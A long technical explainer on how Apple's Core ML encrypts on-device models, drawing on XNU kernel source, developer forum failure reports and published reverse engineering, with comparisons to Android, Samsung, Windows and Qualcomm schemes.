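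Resetting the card ends the session. The owner then has to encrypt the model key again for the new session, but not the model. If a model runs across four cards, the owner has to encrypt the key once for each card. Qualcomm also warns that decryption is slow in the initial release, so users of large models may have to raise the time limit for loading.

This arrangement would be hard to copy on a phone, because a phone's processors generally share memory, whereas the card has its own, and because a model's owner can't deal individually with millions of customers as it can with a few servers. The arrangement also doesn't stop the host from sending the model inputs and collecting the answers. The feature's current status is uncertain. Qualcomm's *Install Cloud AI SDKs* page still lists the encryption tool in an example from version 1.20, but the newer guide's menu, visible on Qualcomm's *ONNX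 Runtime* page, has no entry for Model IP.

The table sets these designs beside Core ML. The Android row describes what a developer could build, since Google supplies only the virtual machine.

| Scheme | Who issues the model key | Location of the key | Location of the plaintext model | Who may load the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core ML | Apple's server | Apple's server, the developer's key file and each phone; Apple does not specify how the phone stores it | Memory; Apple does not specify which process | Apple documents no list of permitted apps; the key appears to belong to the developer's team |
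| Knox ML (withdrawn) | The developer's encryption tool, for each package | Encrypted inside the package; the key that unlocks it is in the phone's TEE | The Knox ML Service, other system services and the chosen processor | Apps that match the policy by name, signing key and version |
| Unity | The developer | Wherever the developer puts it, and the app's memory during loading | The app's process | Any program that has the key |
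| Windows ML | The developer | Wherever the developer puts it, and the app's memory during loading | The app's process | Any program that has the key |
| Android protected virtual machine | The developer's own server | Inside the virtual machine | The virtual machine's memory | Code that the developer's server accepts |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 | The model's owner | The owner's trusted machine and the card | The card's memory | Cards for which the owner has encrypted the key |

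## What Apple's kernel source shows about decryption in memory

A developer on Apple's forums had an encrypted Core ML model that worked in a demonstration app but failed to load in the main app. Core ML gave the error "failed to invoke mremap_encrypted with result = -1, error = 12" (*Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error*). In *Bundle encrypted CoreML model within a third-party framework* (2021), another developer reported a failure in the same call.

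The system call mremap_encrypted is a request from a program to the kernel. Apple publishes much of the source code of XNU, the kernel that iPhones and Macs share, so outsiders can read what happens when Core ML makes this request. The source shows that the system decrypts a model in pieces, and outsiders can use it to narrow down where the plaintext ends up, though they cannot see the decryption routine.

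### A mechanism built for programs

Apple encrypts App Store programs as well as models, and the kernel was decrypting programs in memory before Core ML encryption existed. A kernel header file from 2020 lists encrypted models as a separate type of content from encrypted programs, with 0 for an unencrypted file, 1 for "App binary is encrypted" and 2 for "ML Model is encrypted".

The code for the system call, mremap_encrypted, is in *bsd/kern/kern_mman.c* in a release from version 7195 of Apple's kernel, which belongs to the iOS 14 generation. The same file in an older release, from version 6153, already contains the call but rejects the number for models. Apple must have added support for models between the two releases, which fits its announcement of Core ML encryption in June 2020.

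The addition was small. The kernel requests a decrypter, the component that does the decryption, under the name "com.apple.unfree" for both programs and models. Apple protects App Store programs with FairPlay, its digital rights management system, so the shared name suggests that FairPlay also handles models. The kernel does not specify whether a file is a program or a model, so the decrypter presumably determines this from the file.

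The kernel normally decrypts memory only if it is executable, meaning that the processor may run its contents as code. Model weights are only data, so the kernel waives this requirement for the "model decryption flow", according to a comment in Apple's *osfmk/vm/vm_map.c*.

The header file also defines a 48-byte label for encrypted models. It holds a version number, the model's original size and 32 bytes reserved for later use. The size field suggests that encryption can change a file's length, perhaps by padding it, and that software needs the original size to find where the real data ends. The system call does not read this label, so Core ML or the decrypter probably does.

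### What happens during the call

Before Core ML can make the call, the encrypted file has to be mapped. To map a file, the kernel reserves a range of addresses in a process's memory and links them to the file, usually without reading it yet. A program can then use the file's contents as if they were already in memory, but at this stage it would find only ciphertext.

Core ML then calls mremap_encrypted with the start of the range, its length, the kind of content and two numbers that describe a type of processor, but no key. The processor numbers are useful for programs, which can contain separate versions for different chips, but probably have little purpose for a model.

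The kernel checks that the range starts at a valid boundary and that a file backs it. It looks up the file's path and passes it to the decrypter along with the processor numbers. If the decrypter is ready to handle the file, the kernel replaces the encrypted mapping with one that supplies plaintext at the same addresses.

The order of these steps helps explain the developer's error. Error 12 is the standard code for a lack of memory, but this call also returns it when the kernel cannot create a decrypter for any reason except a lack of privilege, which has its own code. The affected phones ran iOS 14.5 and 14.6, from the same generation as this source. The call therefore most likely failed before the kernel decrypted any of the model, and freeing memory would not have helped.

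The published function does not check which app is making the request. The decrypter can reject requests, so it probably contains Apple's rules about which apps may open a model, but outsiders cannot read its code. The sandbox still limits which files an app can map.

### How an encrypted page becomes readable

The kernel manages memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, which are 16 KiB on current iPhones. A pager is the part of the kernel that supplies a page's contents when a program needs them. The "apple protect" pager does this for encrypted files. Apple's copyright on its source code dates from 2006, before the first iPhone, and the comment at the top of the code still describes only encrypted programs.

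The pager works like this:

1. The system call places the pager behind the addresses that previously led to the encrypted file. It does not decrypt anything yet.
2. Code in the process touches an address whose page is not in memory. The processor interrupts that code and hands control to the kernel, an event called a page fault.
3. The kernel finds the matching encrypted page, reading it from storage if necessary. It reaches this page through its own memory, separately from the app's.
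4. The pager takes an empty page and calls the decryption routine, which fills it with plaintext 4,096 bytes at a time. If part of the page lies outside the encrypted range, the pager simply copies that part.
5. The kernel makes the new page available to the process. The interrupted code continues and reads the plaintext as if it had been there all along.

The app's code needs no special instructions for any of this. To Core ML, the model looks like an ordinary file in memory.

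The pager also gives the decryption routine each piece's position. According to a comment in Apple's code, the routine needs the correct position "to use the right key". This could mean that different parts of a file have different keys, or that the position is used in the decryption in some other way. In either case, the routine must be able to decrypt a piece from the middle of a file without starting at the beginning, because programs can access pages in any order.

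If the routine fails on a page, the pager waits 10 milliseconds and lets the app try again. Apple explains in a comment that the decryption code might not be running yet. A page that could never be decrypted would presumably leave the app hanging with no error message.

### Why the pager never writes plaintext to storage

When a device runs short of memory, the kernel has to reclaim pages. It must preserve the contents of any page a program has changed, which on a Mac can mean writing them to storage. It can discard an unchanged page that was loaded from a file, because it can read the same data from the file again.

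After writing the plaintext into a page, the pager marks the page as unchanged, so the kernel can discard the plaintext and decrypt the page again when a program next needs it. The kernel should never need to write such a page out, and the function for doing so only halts the system with an error.

This is good evidence for Apple's promise that the decrypted model "only exists in memory", but it covers only the pages that the pager supplies, not copies of them. If a program changes one of these pages, the kernel gives it a private copy. That copy is ordinary memory, and so is any buffer into which Core ML copies the weights. The kernel may have to save the contents of either when memory runs short.

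It is less clear how long the plaintext stays in memory. The kernel keeps up to 20 of these pagers after programs stop using them, so decrypted pages may stay in memory after the app unloads the model.

### A 100 MiB model

Suppose that a compiled model has 100 MiB of encrypted weights, and that they start at a page boundary:

*100 MiB ÷ 16 KiB per page = 6,400 pages*

*6,400 pages × 4 pieces per page = 25,600 calls to the decryption routine*

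The kernel makes all 25,600 calls only if something accesses every page. Just after the system call, it may have made none. Core ML might then read a few pages to prepare the model, and the first prediction would probably load most of the rest, because an ordinary neural network uses nearly all its weights for every input. If the kernel later discards half the pages to free memory, the next prediction requires another 12,800 calls.

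Decrypting in pieces lets an app start using a large model before the whole file is decrypted, and lets the kernel reclaim memory with little overhead. It does little to keep the weights secret, because the pager handles every read from inside the process the same way. Code that can read the mapped range gets plaintext even from pages that Core ML has not used yet.

The decrypter also has to remain available for as long as the model is mapped, because the system may have to reload and decrypt a discarded page at any time. The system therefore cannot decrypt the model once and discard the key, as an app might with its own encryption scheme.

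### The app needs the weights but not the key

In Apple's *osfmk/kern/page_decrypt.h*, the kernel's record of a decrypter contains the address of its decryption routine and a pointer to private data. The kernel passes that pointer to the routine with every piece of data to be decrypted. The private data could contain the key or a reference to a key that another component holds. In either case, the app doesn't receive the key.

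Core ML can therefore keep the key outside the app while the kernel maps plaintext weights into the app's memory. With Unity and Windows ML, the key and the plaintext weights both end up in the app's process, whereas Knox ML kept both out of it.

The kernel puts the plaintext in the memory of whichever process makes the system call. This is most likely the app's process, because Core ML is a library that apps load into their own processes, and developers received the error messages through their own apps. But Core ML could also have a system process make the call and pass any error back to the app.

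Wherever the mapping is, Apple's kernel code gives the plaintext the same access permissions that the encrypted mapping had and adds no further barrier, so a process that could read the ciphertext can also read the weights.

Encrypted App Store programs have had this weakness for years. SensePost's *Decrypting iPhone Apps* (2011) describes recovering a readable program from the memory of a jailbroken iPhone. Lecture slides from a security group at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2012) note that iOS places a decrypted program "in memory (only!)", and Apple later described its models in a similar way. IAIK's *iOS Application Security* (2024), a lecture from Graz University of Technology, still lists reading an app's memory on a jailbroken device as a way to remove the encryption.

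Because models use the same pager as programs, the published code gives no reason to expect that models are safer against someone with that kind of access. The comparison is not exact, because the processor runs a program directly from the decrypted pages, whereas Core ML may rearrange a model's weights before using them. A thief might therefore find the weights in a less convenient form, or find several copies.

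### What the published code leaves out

The biggest gap in the published source is the decryption routine. Apple has published the interface through which the kernel calls it, but not which cipher it uses, how it finds the right key or when it refuses a request. It is therefore unclear from the source whether the key is ever in the kernel's memory, where an attacker who controlled the kernel might read it.

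The number of calls is weak evidence that the main processor has some usable form of the key while the model is loaded, because sending 25,600 separate pieces to the Secure Enclave would probably be slow. Apple could instead have used dedicated hardware that decrypts data without revealing the key, and the published code doesn't rule that out.

The source releases described here are also old, dating from 2020 and 2021. Levin (2024), in *‘tis the Season*, put XNU at version 11215 in the first test release of iOS 18, compared with 7195 in this source. Levin, a co-founder of Dataflow Forensics, added that some parts of the kernel remain closed even after Apple publishes the rest. Apple has since reached version 27 of its operating systems and may have changed how models pass through the kernel.

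The kernel source shows what happens to the weights only until they reach the process that mapped them. It does not show what Core ML then does with them, including whether it leaves copies in memory used by the graphics processor or the Neural Engine.

Two forum threads suggest that the later steps vary between processors. In *App cannot run encrypted model with CPU only*, a developer could decrypt and load a model, but when the app restricted the work to the main processor, predictions failed with an error that an input file was not in the correct format. This route may have tried to read the encrypted file directly instead of through the pager.

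The other thread, *coreml uses xcrun command to compile encrypted model, ios15 device reports error*, quotes an iOS 15 error that refers to a file from an encrypted model. The file is in a cache folder called "clones", which belongs to com.apple.aned, a background process for the Neural Engine. So at least some phones were set up to look for the model outside the app's own files, but the message does not show whether the cached version was encrypted.

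## What developers' failure reports reveal

Developers have been posting on Apple's forum about broken encrypted models since at least 2021. They often paste the full error message, and some of these messages show components and steps that Apple's documentation leaves out. Developers also describe how the system behaves on customers' devices, years after the 2020 talk and the published kernel source.

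### The July 2025 outage

In July 2025 an app suddenly stopped loading its encrypted models, both in the released version and in the developer's test copy, although the developer had not changed the code. *ML models failed to decrypt and load* gives the error as "Fetching decryption key from server failed: noEntryFound("No records found")", followed by advice to check the team ID.

The developer considered creating a new key, but the models already on customers' phones needed the old one, so a new key would have helped those customers only after they installed an update. *Reply to coreml Fetching decryption key from server failed* (2025) describes creating new keys, after which the models still failed to load. The advice about the team ID was probably irrelevant.

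The failure lasted about a day. Another team replied that all its production users had hit the same error the day before and that loading had since returned to normal. The team suspected a temporary fault in Apple's key service. Its reply became the accepted answer, and the thread contains no reply from Apple. The team was very likely right, because separate teams had the same error at the same time and the second team's models loaded again without a new release.

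*Fetching decryption key from server failed* (2023) describes an earlier failure, from May 2023, in which an app's models stopped loading after an update. The server was returning status 503, the standard web code for a temporarily unavailable service, with a suggested wait of 35 seconds. Restarting the phone and deleting the app did not help, and deleting the app may have made things worse if it also removed a stored key.

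These episodes are hard to square with Apple's 2020 statement that after the first load Core ML "won't ever need to fetch that key again". If that were always true, an outage would lock out only people who had not yet loaded the model. The second team may have meant all the users whose errors it saw, who could have been mostly new. Or phones may sometimes request a key they already have, perhaps because an update has replaced the model or because stored keys expire. The 2023 failure began with an update, which fits the replaced-model explanation. Nobody in these threads described the obvious check of testing a phone that had loaded the same model the day before.

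Every new customer depends on Apple's server at least once, and the developer can't repair that server or switch to another. *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* recommends loading the model when the user first opens the app, which helps with a weak signal but not with an outage. An unencrypted copy of a smaller, less valuable model would be a safer fallback than an unencrypted copy of the real one.

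### Signs of CloudKit behind the key server

The error messages suggest that Apple stores model keys in CloudKit, the database service that lets apps keep data in iCloud. The 2023 message contained CloudKit error codes. The more detailed message from July 2025 included "Zone does not exist". A zone is a section of a CloudKit database, and the missing zone's name ended in a ten-character code in the same format as Apple's team identifiers.

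Apple therefore probably keeps each team's keys in a separate zone. That would explain the two different messages during the outage, since one lookup found no record and the other found no zone. The 2025 message also contained the path of a source file, in a layout typical of a server program written in Swift, Apple's programming language. So a separate key server may receive the phone's request and look up the key in CloudKit. Such a server could also decide which requests to refuse, but the messages contain nothing about how it would decide.

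Creating keys seems to rely on the same service. In *Xcode Cannot generate model encryption key*, Xcode told a developer who had already signed in with an Apple ID to do so. Reinstalling Xcode did not help. *Reply to Xcode Cannot generate model encryption key* (2021) attributes the problem to iCloud for at least one person. In *Xcode Cannot generate coreml model encryption key*, another developer lost the ability to create keys and to decrypt existing models at the same time. Trying other teams did not help, which suggests that the fault went beyond one team's missing records.

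### Macs that refuse encrypted models

In September 2025 a developer tried the same encrypted model on several Macs. It loaded on MacBook Airs with Apple's M2 and M4 chips but failed to load on a 2019 Intel MacBook Air, with the error "Operation not supported on this platform" (*Core ML model decryption on Intel chips*, 2025). An unencrypted version loaded on the Intel machine, so the problem was the encryption. Another developer then reported the same error on an Intel MacBook Pro. Apple's instructions for encrypting a model don't mention a chip requirement.

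The Intel MacBook Air had a T2, the security chip in Apple's later Intel Macs, which includes a Secure Enclave. The machine could not load the model, which suggests that having a Secure Enclave is not enough. Core ML's encryption may still use the Secure Enclave, but require the newer version in Apple's own chips, or require it to be on the same chip as the main processor. Or Apple may never have built the model decrypter for Intel Macs.

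Encrypted models can fail even on a Mac with the right chip if the owner has turned off System Integrity Protection. This macOS feature stops even an administrator's software from altering the system or tampering with protected programs. *CoreML SIP error should be more explicit* reports that, with the feature off, encrypted models fail with the message "Failed to generate key request" and error -42187. The developer who posted the report asked only for a clearer message. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, called the request reasonable and did not dispute the cause.

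FairPlay is the likely link. Tsai notes in *iOS Apps on Mac Require System Integrity Protection* that turning off System Integrity Protection on a Mac with Apple silicon also disables FairPlay, so iPhone apps from the App Store no longer run. Pastuszak found that FairPlay handles both downloading model keys and decrypting models. If FairPlay is the link, fetching the key before turning off System Integrity Protection probably would not work either, though nobody in the thread reported trying it.

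Turning off System Integrity Protection is the closest Mac equivalent to jailbreaking an iPhone, because it makes other programs much easier to inspect. Apple's system therefore has a defence against curious owners that Apple did not mention when it presented the feature. The defence also affects some honest customers. One developer estimated that 1% to 2% of the app's users had System Integrity Protection turned off. The Mac reports are not evidence that a jailbroken iPhone has the same defence.

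### Decryption sessions that outlive the app

Another error, code -42905, has troubled developers for more than five years. *CoreML fails to decrypt a model* (2021) reports that an app with ten encrypted models crashed after being opened and closed six or seven times. The models loaded again after about ten hours, and the developer suspected that the iPhone was blocking the app for suspicious behaviour. *Reply to CoreML fails to decrypt a model* (2021) describes the same error that autumn on a single phone, which another developer fixed by restarting the phone.

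*CoreML model decryption fails after repeatedly loading the same model (iOS)* describes a June 2022 test that narrowed down the cause. A program loaded one model repeatedly on a freshly restarted phone. The first 99 loads succeeded, and the hundredth failed with the message that Core ML could not set up a "decrypt context". The accepted reply, apparently from someone at Apple, said, "We limit the number of active decrypt sessions for every app." The program had kept every copy of the model in memory, and each copy held a session open. Releasing each copy before loading the next solved the problem.

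The reply did not explain why the test completed fewer loads each time the developer reran it without restarting the phone, in the worst case only one. If all the sessions had closed when the program ended, each run should have started afresh. Leftover sessions would also explain the 2021 crashes. Loading ten models at each of six or seven launches would open 60 to 70 sessions, which could exceed what remained of the limit on a phone that had been running for a while.

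*Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error*, a developer's report from June 2026, supports this explanation. The developer reproduced the failure by launching an app, loading an encrypted model and forcing the app to close, a few hundred times over. Reinstalling the app helped for a while, and restarting the phone helped for longer. The developer later added that the problem disappeared if the app released the model as it closed. But an app may not be able to do this if it crashes or if the system kills it to free memory.

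So a component outside the app appears to count the open sessions, and it does not always detect that an app is no longer running. It may well also hold the key or a reference to it, which would be consistent with the kernel source. Because the component is outside the app, a developer cannot clear a stuck session, and a customer may have to restart the phone.

It is also unclear how developers should avoid the limit. In *Reply to CoreML model load failed with this error* (2023), a developer whose model took about ten seconds to load asked Apple whether keeping it loaded for as long as the app was running counted as the "leak" an earlier reply had warned about. Someone was still asking for guidance three months later. Keeping one copy loaded is probably safe, since the trouble in the 2022 case came from holding many copies.

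### Models that load but do not run properly

An encrypted model that loads successfully may still fail to run on some processors. In *App cannot run encrypted model with CPU only*, a developer reports that an encrypted model failed when restricted to the CPU, although the unencrypted version ran under the same restriction. The CPU-only route therefore probably skipped the decryption step. Lifting the restriction made the encrypted model work, but the developer had imposed it because letting Core ML use other processors affected the model's accuracy.

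*coreml uses xcrun command to compile encrypted model, ios15 device reports error* describes an encrypted model that still produced results on iOS 15 despite the Neural Engine error, but they differed slightly from the unencrypted model's. Core ML may have fallen back on another processor, which rounds numbers differently. The encrypted model worked correctly on iOS 16, so Apple seems to have fixed the fault.

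Developers can easily miss such problems before release. The iPhone simulator, which runs apps on a developer's Mac, apparently cannot decrypt models. The workaround in *Reply to Local CoreML Model Encryption in Simulator* (2025) is to encrypt the model only in the release version of the app. This is practical, but it means everyday testing uses an unencrypted model, so a fault in the encrypted version may first appear on a customer's phone. Where the model is stored in the app can also matter. The mremap_encrypted error in *Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error* went away for one team when it moved its models from a separate framework into the main app.

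### A home-made alternative and its cost

In 2026 a developer built their own encryption scheme to prevent theft of a model on iPhones and Macs. The app described in *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model* downloads an encrypted model and gets the key from the developer's server. It stores the key in the keychain, Apple's protected store for passwords and other secrets. The app then decrypts the model in memory and passes the data directly to Core ML, so it never saves a readable file.

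The predictions were accurate, but every one was much slower than with a compiled model on the same device and settings. The developer gave no timings. The faster alternative was to write the decrypted model to a temporary folder, have Core ML compile and load it, and delete the files. That puts plaintext weights on the phone's storage, as Fritz AI's early workaround did, and they might stay there if the app crashed before deleting them.

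Apple's own scheme avoids this choice because the kernel decrypts the model, and app developers cannot add a decrypter to an iPhone's kernel. The developer's question about slow loading from memory has no answer in the thread, so the slowness may be a fault that Apple could fix.

The home-made scheme also exposes more to an attacker who can read the app's memory, because both the key and the weights end up there, as with Unity and Windows ML. The developer found that the decrypted data had to stay in memory while the model was in use. Otherwise, the predictions came out as invalid numbers or the app crashed.

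In return, the developer controls the key server but also has to keep it running. An outage at Apple's key service would not affect the app, and the developer could require a new key request at every launch or stop issuing a key after a leak. For most companies with a large model, Apple's scheme is probably still the better choice, because a slow model annoys every customer every day, while the reported key-server failures have been occasional.

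### Who posts and who answers

The forum is a poor guide to how often these failures happen. Developers whose models load normally have little reason to post, and those who do post rarely know how many of their customers a fault affects. Apple seldom confirms a diagnosis. Quinn's reply about System Integrity Protection is unusual because it came from a named Apple engineer, and even it dealt with the wording of an error message, not with how the check works.

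Developers mostly see symptoms, and a reasonable guess about the cause can be wrong. In 2021, one developer reasonably thought the iPhone was blocking the app as suspicious, since it failed after repeated launches and recovered ten hours later. Later reports point to uncollected sessions instead, but what released them during that time is still unexplained.

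## What reverse engineering of encrypted Core ML models found

Error messages show developers only a little of how Core ML encryption works. In January 2026, Pastuszak published more direct evidence from reverse engineering the compiler that encrypts models on the developer's Mac, the key file that Xcode saves, and Core ML's request for the key. Pastuszak also examined an encrypted model from an app package, then controlled an app while it ran one.

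The study provides some details missing from Apple's documents, including which cipher Core ML uses. But it is a short article by one person, and it does not specify the app, phone or iOS version. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

### The cipher and the key file

A program called coremlc compiles each model and then encrypts it. Pastuszak concluded from this program and the contents of the key file that the cipher is AES-128, a standard cipher that uses the same 128-bit key to encrypt and decrypt data in 16-byte blocks. The key file also contains an initialization vector (IV), a starting value meant to make the same data encrypt differently each time.

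The evidence for AES-128 is fairly strong. Many ciphers need a key and an IV, so the key file alone would not settle the matter, but Pastuszak also studied the program that does the encrypting. The number of possible keys is far too large to search:

*2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸*

A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every possible key, so a thief has to obtain the key or find a copy of the model that the phone has already decrypted.

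Pastuszak does not identify the cipher's mode, which is the rule for applying AES to data longer than one block. The mode could matter because the IV is in the key file, and a developer may use that file for many releases. If Core ML uses the same key and IV each time, anyone could compare the encrypted files from two releases. In CBC, a common mode, the comparison would show only how far into the file the two releases are identical, while in CTR, another common mode, it would show exactly which bits had changed. Neither would reveal the weights by itself, and Core ML may vary the IV in a way the key file does not show.

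According to a comment in Apple's kernel source, the decryption routine needs each piece's position "to use the right key", but Pastuszak describes a single key for the model, stored in the key file. The routine may therefore use the position to calculate the starting value for each piece, though it could also derive several keys from the one in the file.

An encrypted model is easy to recognise inside an app package because it has an extra folder for encryption information and its unreadable files contain the letters LMNE. Pastuszak takes these to stand for "Encrypted Model" or something similar. Programs often store short labels backwards, and ENML would fit that reading. The encrypted data begins with an 80-byte header that coremlc leaves unencrypted. Apple's 2020 kernel source defines a 48-byte label for encrypted models, so Apple may have enlarged the label since then, or the label may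 be only part of the header. Pastuszak worked out how coremlc adds the header but could not decrypt the model without its key.

### What the phone sends to get a key

Apple's server has a copy of the key, so Pastuszak next looked at how a phone requests it. The exchange uses protobuf, a compact format for structured messages between programs. The request contained a key identifier, the model's name and the developer's team identifier. The use of a team identifier is consistent with error messages from the 2025 outage, which suggested that Apple stores each team's keys separately.

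None of these fields is very secret. The app package contains the model's name and the team identifier, and the phone probably reads the key identifier from there too.

The request therefore probably includes something that is harder to imitate. Pastuszak found that Apple had heavily obfuscated the code that builds the request, deliberately making it hard to understand. Pastuszak wondered whether a changed request could make the server return a "raw key", but the obfuscation prevented a test.

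Apple's system for protecting streamed video, FairPlay Streaming, gives some idea of what else the request might contain. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) describes FairPlay as part of a comparison based on public documents. A video request includes an anonymous device identifier, the player app's certificate and a value that prevents someone from reusing an old reply. The device encrypts all of this so that only the video company's key server can read it. Core ML may well send a similar message, but nobody has shown that it does.

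### What the phone keeps

The server's reply contains a signed key, which the phone stores and later accesses through what Pastuszak calls a "persistent key". The signature shows who issued the key and that nobody has altered it, but it does not hide the key. The phone probably also encrypts the stored key, since Pastuszak could not read it directly. The code for this step is obfuscated too, and the study does not establish what protects the key.

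FairPlay Streaming also has a persistent key. Rafi and colleagues explain that when a video company allows offline viewing, the device saves a record in its file system, linked to that device, that includes the key's expiry time. If Core ML keeps a similar record, a thief could not use it on another phone. Expiry times would also fit the signs that phones sometimes request a model key again.

Pastuszak's finding that FairPlay both downloads the key and decrypts the model agrees with the kernel source. For App Store programs, according to Meituan Technology Team's *Analysis of Apple FairPlay DRM*, a kernel driver and a background process called fairplayd split the work.

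That process, or one like it, may be what loses track of decryption sessions in *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error*. If the model key is in that process or in the kernel driver, that would explain why Pastuszak controlled the app but did not get the key.

### Using the model without decrypting it

Pastuszak succeeded by letting the app load its model normally and then attaching a debugger, a tool for pausing and controlling a running program. Pastuszak could then have the app make predictions from chosen inputs, but never recovered the key from the phone or produced a decrypted copy of the model. Pastuszak called the method ugly but said it allowed the use of "other people's encrypted CoreML models".

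This limits what the encryption can do, although the attacker needs considerable control over the phone. iOS normally lets a debugger control only apps built for testing, so someone targeting an App Store app would probably need a jailbroken phone. On a Mac, turning off System Integrity Protection to get similar control would stop the encrypted model from loading.

A company that keeps its model on a server can charge for each answer and block a customer who asks for suspiciously many. An attacker who controls the app on their own phone avoids both. The number of answers can also be large. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, measured how long Apple's own text-message filters took to classify a message on a virtual iPhone. The slowest result was 52 milliseconds:

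*86,400 seconds per day ÷ 0.052 seconds ≈ 1.7 million answers per day*

A thief could use that many outputs to train an imitation of the model. Its quality would depend on the model and on whether the thief has suitable inputs. Pastuszak did not try to train one.

An attacker also doesn't need the weights to look for inputs that fool the model. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters into 20 test messages, and one of Apple's filters changed its verdict on 13 of them. They had a readable copy of the filter, but the test used only its answers. Someone with Pastuszak's kind of access could run the same test on an encrypted model, so encryption would not stop that person from practising on a bank's liveness model, even if that was the bank's main reason for encrypting it.

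The encryption still prevents the attacker from retraining the model, and from putting it into a competing product without also running the original app on an Apple device. It also prevents them from using the weights to calculate which small change to an input would do the most damage, which is usually much more efficient than trial and error. Android models can be reused through an app's own code in the same way.

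### Decrypted copies in memory

A public tool goes further than Pastuszak did. Its author says it recovers decrypted Core ML models from running apps and reports testing it on iOS 15.8.3, a version for older iPhones.

If the tool works as its author says, someone who controlled the phone could get a readable copy of the model, even though the stored file remained encrypted. The kernel source also suggests this, and it does not conflict with Pastuszak's failure to get the key. Nobody appears to have published a test on a current version of iOS, and Apple may have changed the design since iOS 15.

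Other recent research provides only indirect support. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android component from Google, argues that encryption does not stop someone with privileged access from capturing a model as it loads. But the researchers did not have to overcome encryption, because they recovered SafetyCore's model from storage. Their argument also relies partly on most model-running software being open source, which makes the loading step easy to find, whereas Core ML is closed source.

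Agyemang and colleagues studied 1,137 model files that Apple itself ships with iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs. They found readable weights in 368 and did not recognise encryption in any of the file formats. Some of the evidence for readable weights is weak, because in 43 weight files, which make up more than half of the readable data by size, every number sampled was the same. Still, Apple appears not to use Core ML's encryption for most of its own models, and may not use it for any. The researchers did not test models that app developers had encrypted, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Pastuszak's.

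Researchers converted 155 of Apple's compiled models into a form that Apple's public desktop tools could load and run. Some models could not be converted, and those that were may not behave exactly like the originals. Still, the work suggests that compilation does not reliably stop a thief from using a model once it has been decrypted.

### The Secure Enclave claim

People often assume that the Secure Enclave protects FairPlay's keys. Fora Soft, a video software company, writes that FairPlay's video keys "land in the Secure Enclave". Readers could easily extend that claim to Core ML, since FairPlay handles model keys too.

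Apple has not said this about model keys. Its promise of secure storage is vague, and neither that promise nor the answer in *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* specifies where the phone keeps them.

The claim is almost certainly true in a weak sense. According to Apple's security guide, the keys that protect a phone's file system depend on a secret unique to that phone's Secure Enclave, so a model key saved in an ordinary file would be useless to a thief who moved the storage chip to another phone. But a running, unlocked phone decrypts its files for any software with permission to read them, so this encryption does little against the owner of a jailbroken phone.

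The stronger claim is that the Secure Enclave holds the model key and never releases it to the main processor. Finding the key in the phone's ordinary storage would not disprove this, because the Secure Enclave could have encrypted the key before it was stored.

The best circumstantial evidence comes from Macs. *CoreML SIP error should be more explicit* reports that a Mac with System Integrity Protection turned off could not generate a key request. According to Apple's guide to startup security, turning off this protection requires the Permissive Security setting. If the Mac then runs a custom kernel or an untrusted operating system, some decryption keys become unavailable. Perhaps FairPlay needs a key that the hardware withholds in a similar way.

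That explanation is possible, but Apple's guide links the missing keys to a custom kernel, and turning off System Integrity Protection does not by itself install one. FairPlay could just as easily check the setting in software and stop if it is off. The failure on an Intel Mac with a Secure Enclave does not show which explanation is correct.

Speed does not rule out the stronger claim either. Apple's chips have a fast AES engine that encrypts and decrypts files as they move to and from storage. The Secure Enclave sends keys to this engine over a channel that the main processor cannot read. Apple describes this arrangement for users' files, and could in principle have built something similar for models.

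### Hidden code and separate hardware

The heavy obfuscation that Pastuszak met points the other way. Apple would have less reason to disguise code on the main processor if that code never handled anything secret. Tsai (2023), in *Analysis of Obfuscation Techniques Found in FairPlay*, quotes a researcher known as nicolodev on how the disguise works. One technique replaces simple arithmetic with something longer that gives the same result. A well-known example is

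*x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y)*

where XOR and AND compare the two numbers bit by bit. For 3 and 5, the right-hand side is 6 + 2 × 1, which is 8. Apple repeats substitutions of this general kind until the original calculation is hard to see. It also adds conditions that are always true or always false, leading to code that never runs, and rearranges the program so that its order of steps is difficult to follow.

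Obfuscation slows an attacker down, but the processor must still perform the real calculation, and someone who controls the operating system can watch it as often as they like. With hardware isolation, a separate component holds the key and performs the calculation, so the same person could read all the memory available to the main processor and still not find the key.

The obfuscation doesn't prove that FairPlay relies on software alone. A commenter quoted by Tsai suspected that it was an older defence Apple had kept as an extra layer, since newer Macs can prove to Apple's servers that their software is intact. A system can also combine software and hardware protection, using obfuscated code to prepare requests for a key that the hardware protects.

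Google's video protection system, Widevine, shows the difference this choice makes, because Google offers it at three levels. Rafi and colleagues describe the lowest, L3, as software only. Researchers have broken it more than once, including in 2019, when David Buchanan recovered keys by causing errors in the calculation and studying the results. A later Hack.lu talk, *Revisiting Widevine L3*, was billed as also showing how to remove the obfuscation.

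The highest level, L1, keeps both the keys and the decrypted video inside a TEE. Its security record is better but not perfect. Rafi and colleagues cite a researcher who recovered Widevine's device secrets from Qualcomm's TEE. According to the description of a 2025 talk at the reverse-engineering conference Recon, obtaining hardware-protected keys "may be easier than one might expect" under the right conditions.

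L2 is the most useful comparison for Core ML. It decrypts video inside the TEE but then returns the decrypted video to the ordinary system. Samsung's Knox ML made a similar compromise with models. Even if Core ML's keys are in the Secure Enclave, its decrypted weights still seem to end up in ordinary memory.

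## Surveys of apps: how often models are encrypted

A thief can copy an unencrypted model from the app package without controlling a phone that runs the app, so how many developers encrypt their models matters at least as much as how well the encryption works. Researchers have used rough methods to count protected models in Android apps since 2018, but nobody appears to have counted the iPhone apps that use Apple's encryption.

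### Recent surveys

Researchers who surveyed apps in 2025 and 2026 mostly studied which apps use AI and what they use it for. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025), a study of Android apps that use language models, found that most were chatbots. Many of these presumably call a model on a server, so there is no model on the phone to encrypt. There seems to be no published count of encrypted language models on phones.

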